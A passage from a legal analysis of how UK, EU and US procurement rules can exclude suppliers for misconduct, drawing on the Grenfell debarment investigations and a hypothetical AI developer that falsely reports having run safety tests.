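Buyers must also consider misconduct by people and companies linked to the bidder. A "connected person" includes a parent company, subsidiary, director or predecessor company, and its misconduct can count against the bidder. An "associated person" is someone the bidder relies on to qualify for the contract. Suppose a cloud company needed a model made by Northlake, the invented developer from earlier sections, to meet a tender's requirements. Northlake would be an associated person, and the buyer would have to let the cloud company replace Northlake before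 excluding the cloud company.

A minister can put a supplier on the central list after an investigation. The supplier has eight working days to ask a court to suspend the decision before the listing takes effect. A listing lasts up to five years, according to Ashurst's *Procurement Act 2023*. If the ground is mandatory, public authorities must exclude the supplier, although private utilities can choose whether to. If it is discretionary, each buyer decides for itself. Professional misconduct is a discretionary ground, so every buyer would see that a developer had been listed for it, but none would have to reject the developer.

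When the minister excludes a supplier as a threat to national security, the minister specifies which kinds of contract the exclusion covers. The government could in principle keep a developer's model out of defense networks and still let schools buy it. But the minister would have to conclude that the developer actually threatened national security, and a skipped test would not be enough to show that.

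According to the *Debarment Review Service Scope and Remit*, buyers must check the debarment list before admitting a bidder, at each later stage that narrows the field, and before awarding the contract. They must also tell the *Debarment Review Service*, the government unit that investigates suppliers, whenever they exclude a supplier. One hospital's decision to exclude a developer could therefore prompt a national investigation. A copy of the *Debarment List* archived in June 2025 was empty. It is unclear whether ministers had added any names by December 2026.

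### The Grenfell investigations

The fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, killed 72 people in June 2017. In its final report, the public inquiry accused makers of cladding and insulation of manipulating fire tests and misleading customers about the results. The manufacturers' conduct is the nearest precedent for an AI developer lying about its safety tests, because in both cases customers depend on evidence they can't easily check.

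On February 26, 2025, two days after the Act took effect, the government announced that it would investigate seven organizations for professional misconduct: Arconic, Saint-Gobain, Exova, Harley Facades, Kingspan, Rydon and the architects Studio E (Hansard, 2025). Saint-Gobain was included because it owned the insulation maker Celotex at the relevant time. An AI developer's parent company could face an investigation on the same basis, even after selling the developer.

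The government had paused all seven debarment investigations by July. Specification Online's *Investigation into organisations criticised by the Grenfell Tower Inquiry paused after request* (2025) reports that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service asked for the pause to avoid interfering with the criminal investigation. According to The Independent, the debarment investigations were believed to have begun only in March.

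The pause was reasonable, since a debarment report could have revealed evidence or prejudiced a trial. A conviction for corporate manslaughter would also give ministers a mandatory ground for exclusion instead of a discretionary one. But the companies could keep bidding in the meantime unless individual buyers excluded them, because the UK has no equivalent of US suspension. After a fatal AI accident, a UK debarment listing might take longest in the most serious cases.

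### One breach under three systems

Suppose Northlake has promised to have outside experts test each new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In January its managers skip the tests, release a new model and tell the Commission that the tests took place. Internal emails become public in June. The Commission fines Northlake 18 months later. Northlake has told public customers nothing about the tests, and no contract required them.

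A French hospital could exclude Northlake in June if the emails proved grave misconduct, but the exclusion would have to end within three years of the lie. If the hospital waited for the fine and *Vossloh Laeis* applied, the three years would start almost two years after the lie, so the exclusion could last until nearly five years after it.

A British hospital could also exclude Northlake in June if it thought the company was likely to do the same again. It would have good reason to think so if the same managers were still in charge. A minister could put Northlake on a list for all buyers to see, but might wait if the police were investigating the lie.

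In the United States, a debarring official could propose debarment under the FAR's catch-all cause, and the proposal would exclude Northlake across the executive branch that day. The official would have to explain why a false statement to a European regulator made Northlake untrustworthy as a federal contractor. A false statement about safety tests is probably relevant enough, but the official might be reluctant to rely on a foreign decision against an American company.

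| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each public buyer | Each public buyer; a minister can also list the company | One debarring official for the executive branch |
| Proof of misconduct | Any appropriate means | Buyer's or minister's assessment, plus a finding that the problem is continuing or likely to recur | Preponderance of the evidence to debar |
| When exclusion starts | When a buyer decides in a particular tender | When a buyer decides; a listing takes effect after a short waiting period | When the official proposes debarment |
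| Usual maximum | Three years from the relevant event | Five years | Three years |
| Effect on other buyers | None | A misconduct listing lets them exclude but does not require it | All executive agencies must stop new awards, with limited exceptions |

Northlake could avoid exclusion under any of the three systems by dismissing the managers, running the tests and admitting what it had done. The French hospital would have to accept its bid if evidence of these steps proved it reliable, and the British hospital could not exclude it once a repeat was unlikely. The American official would have more freedom to decide whether the steps were enough.
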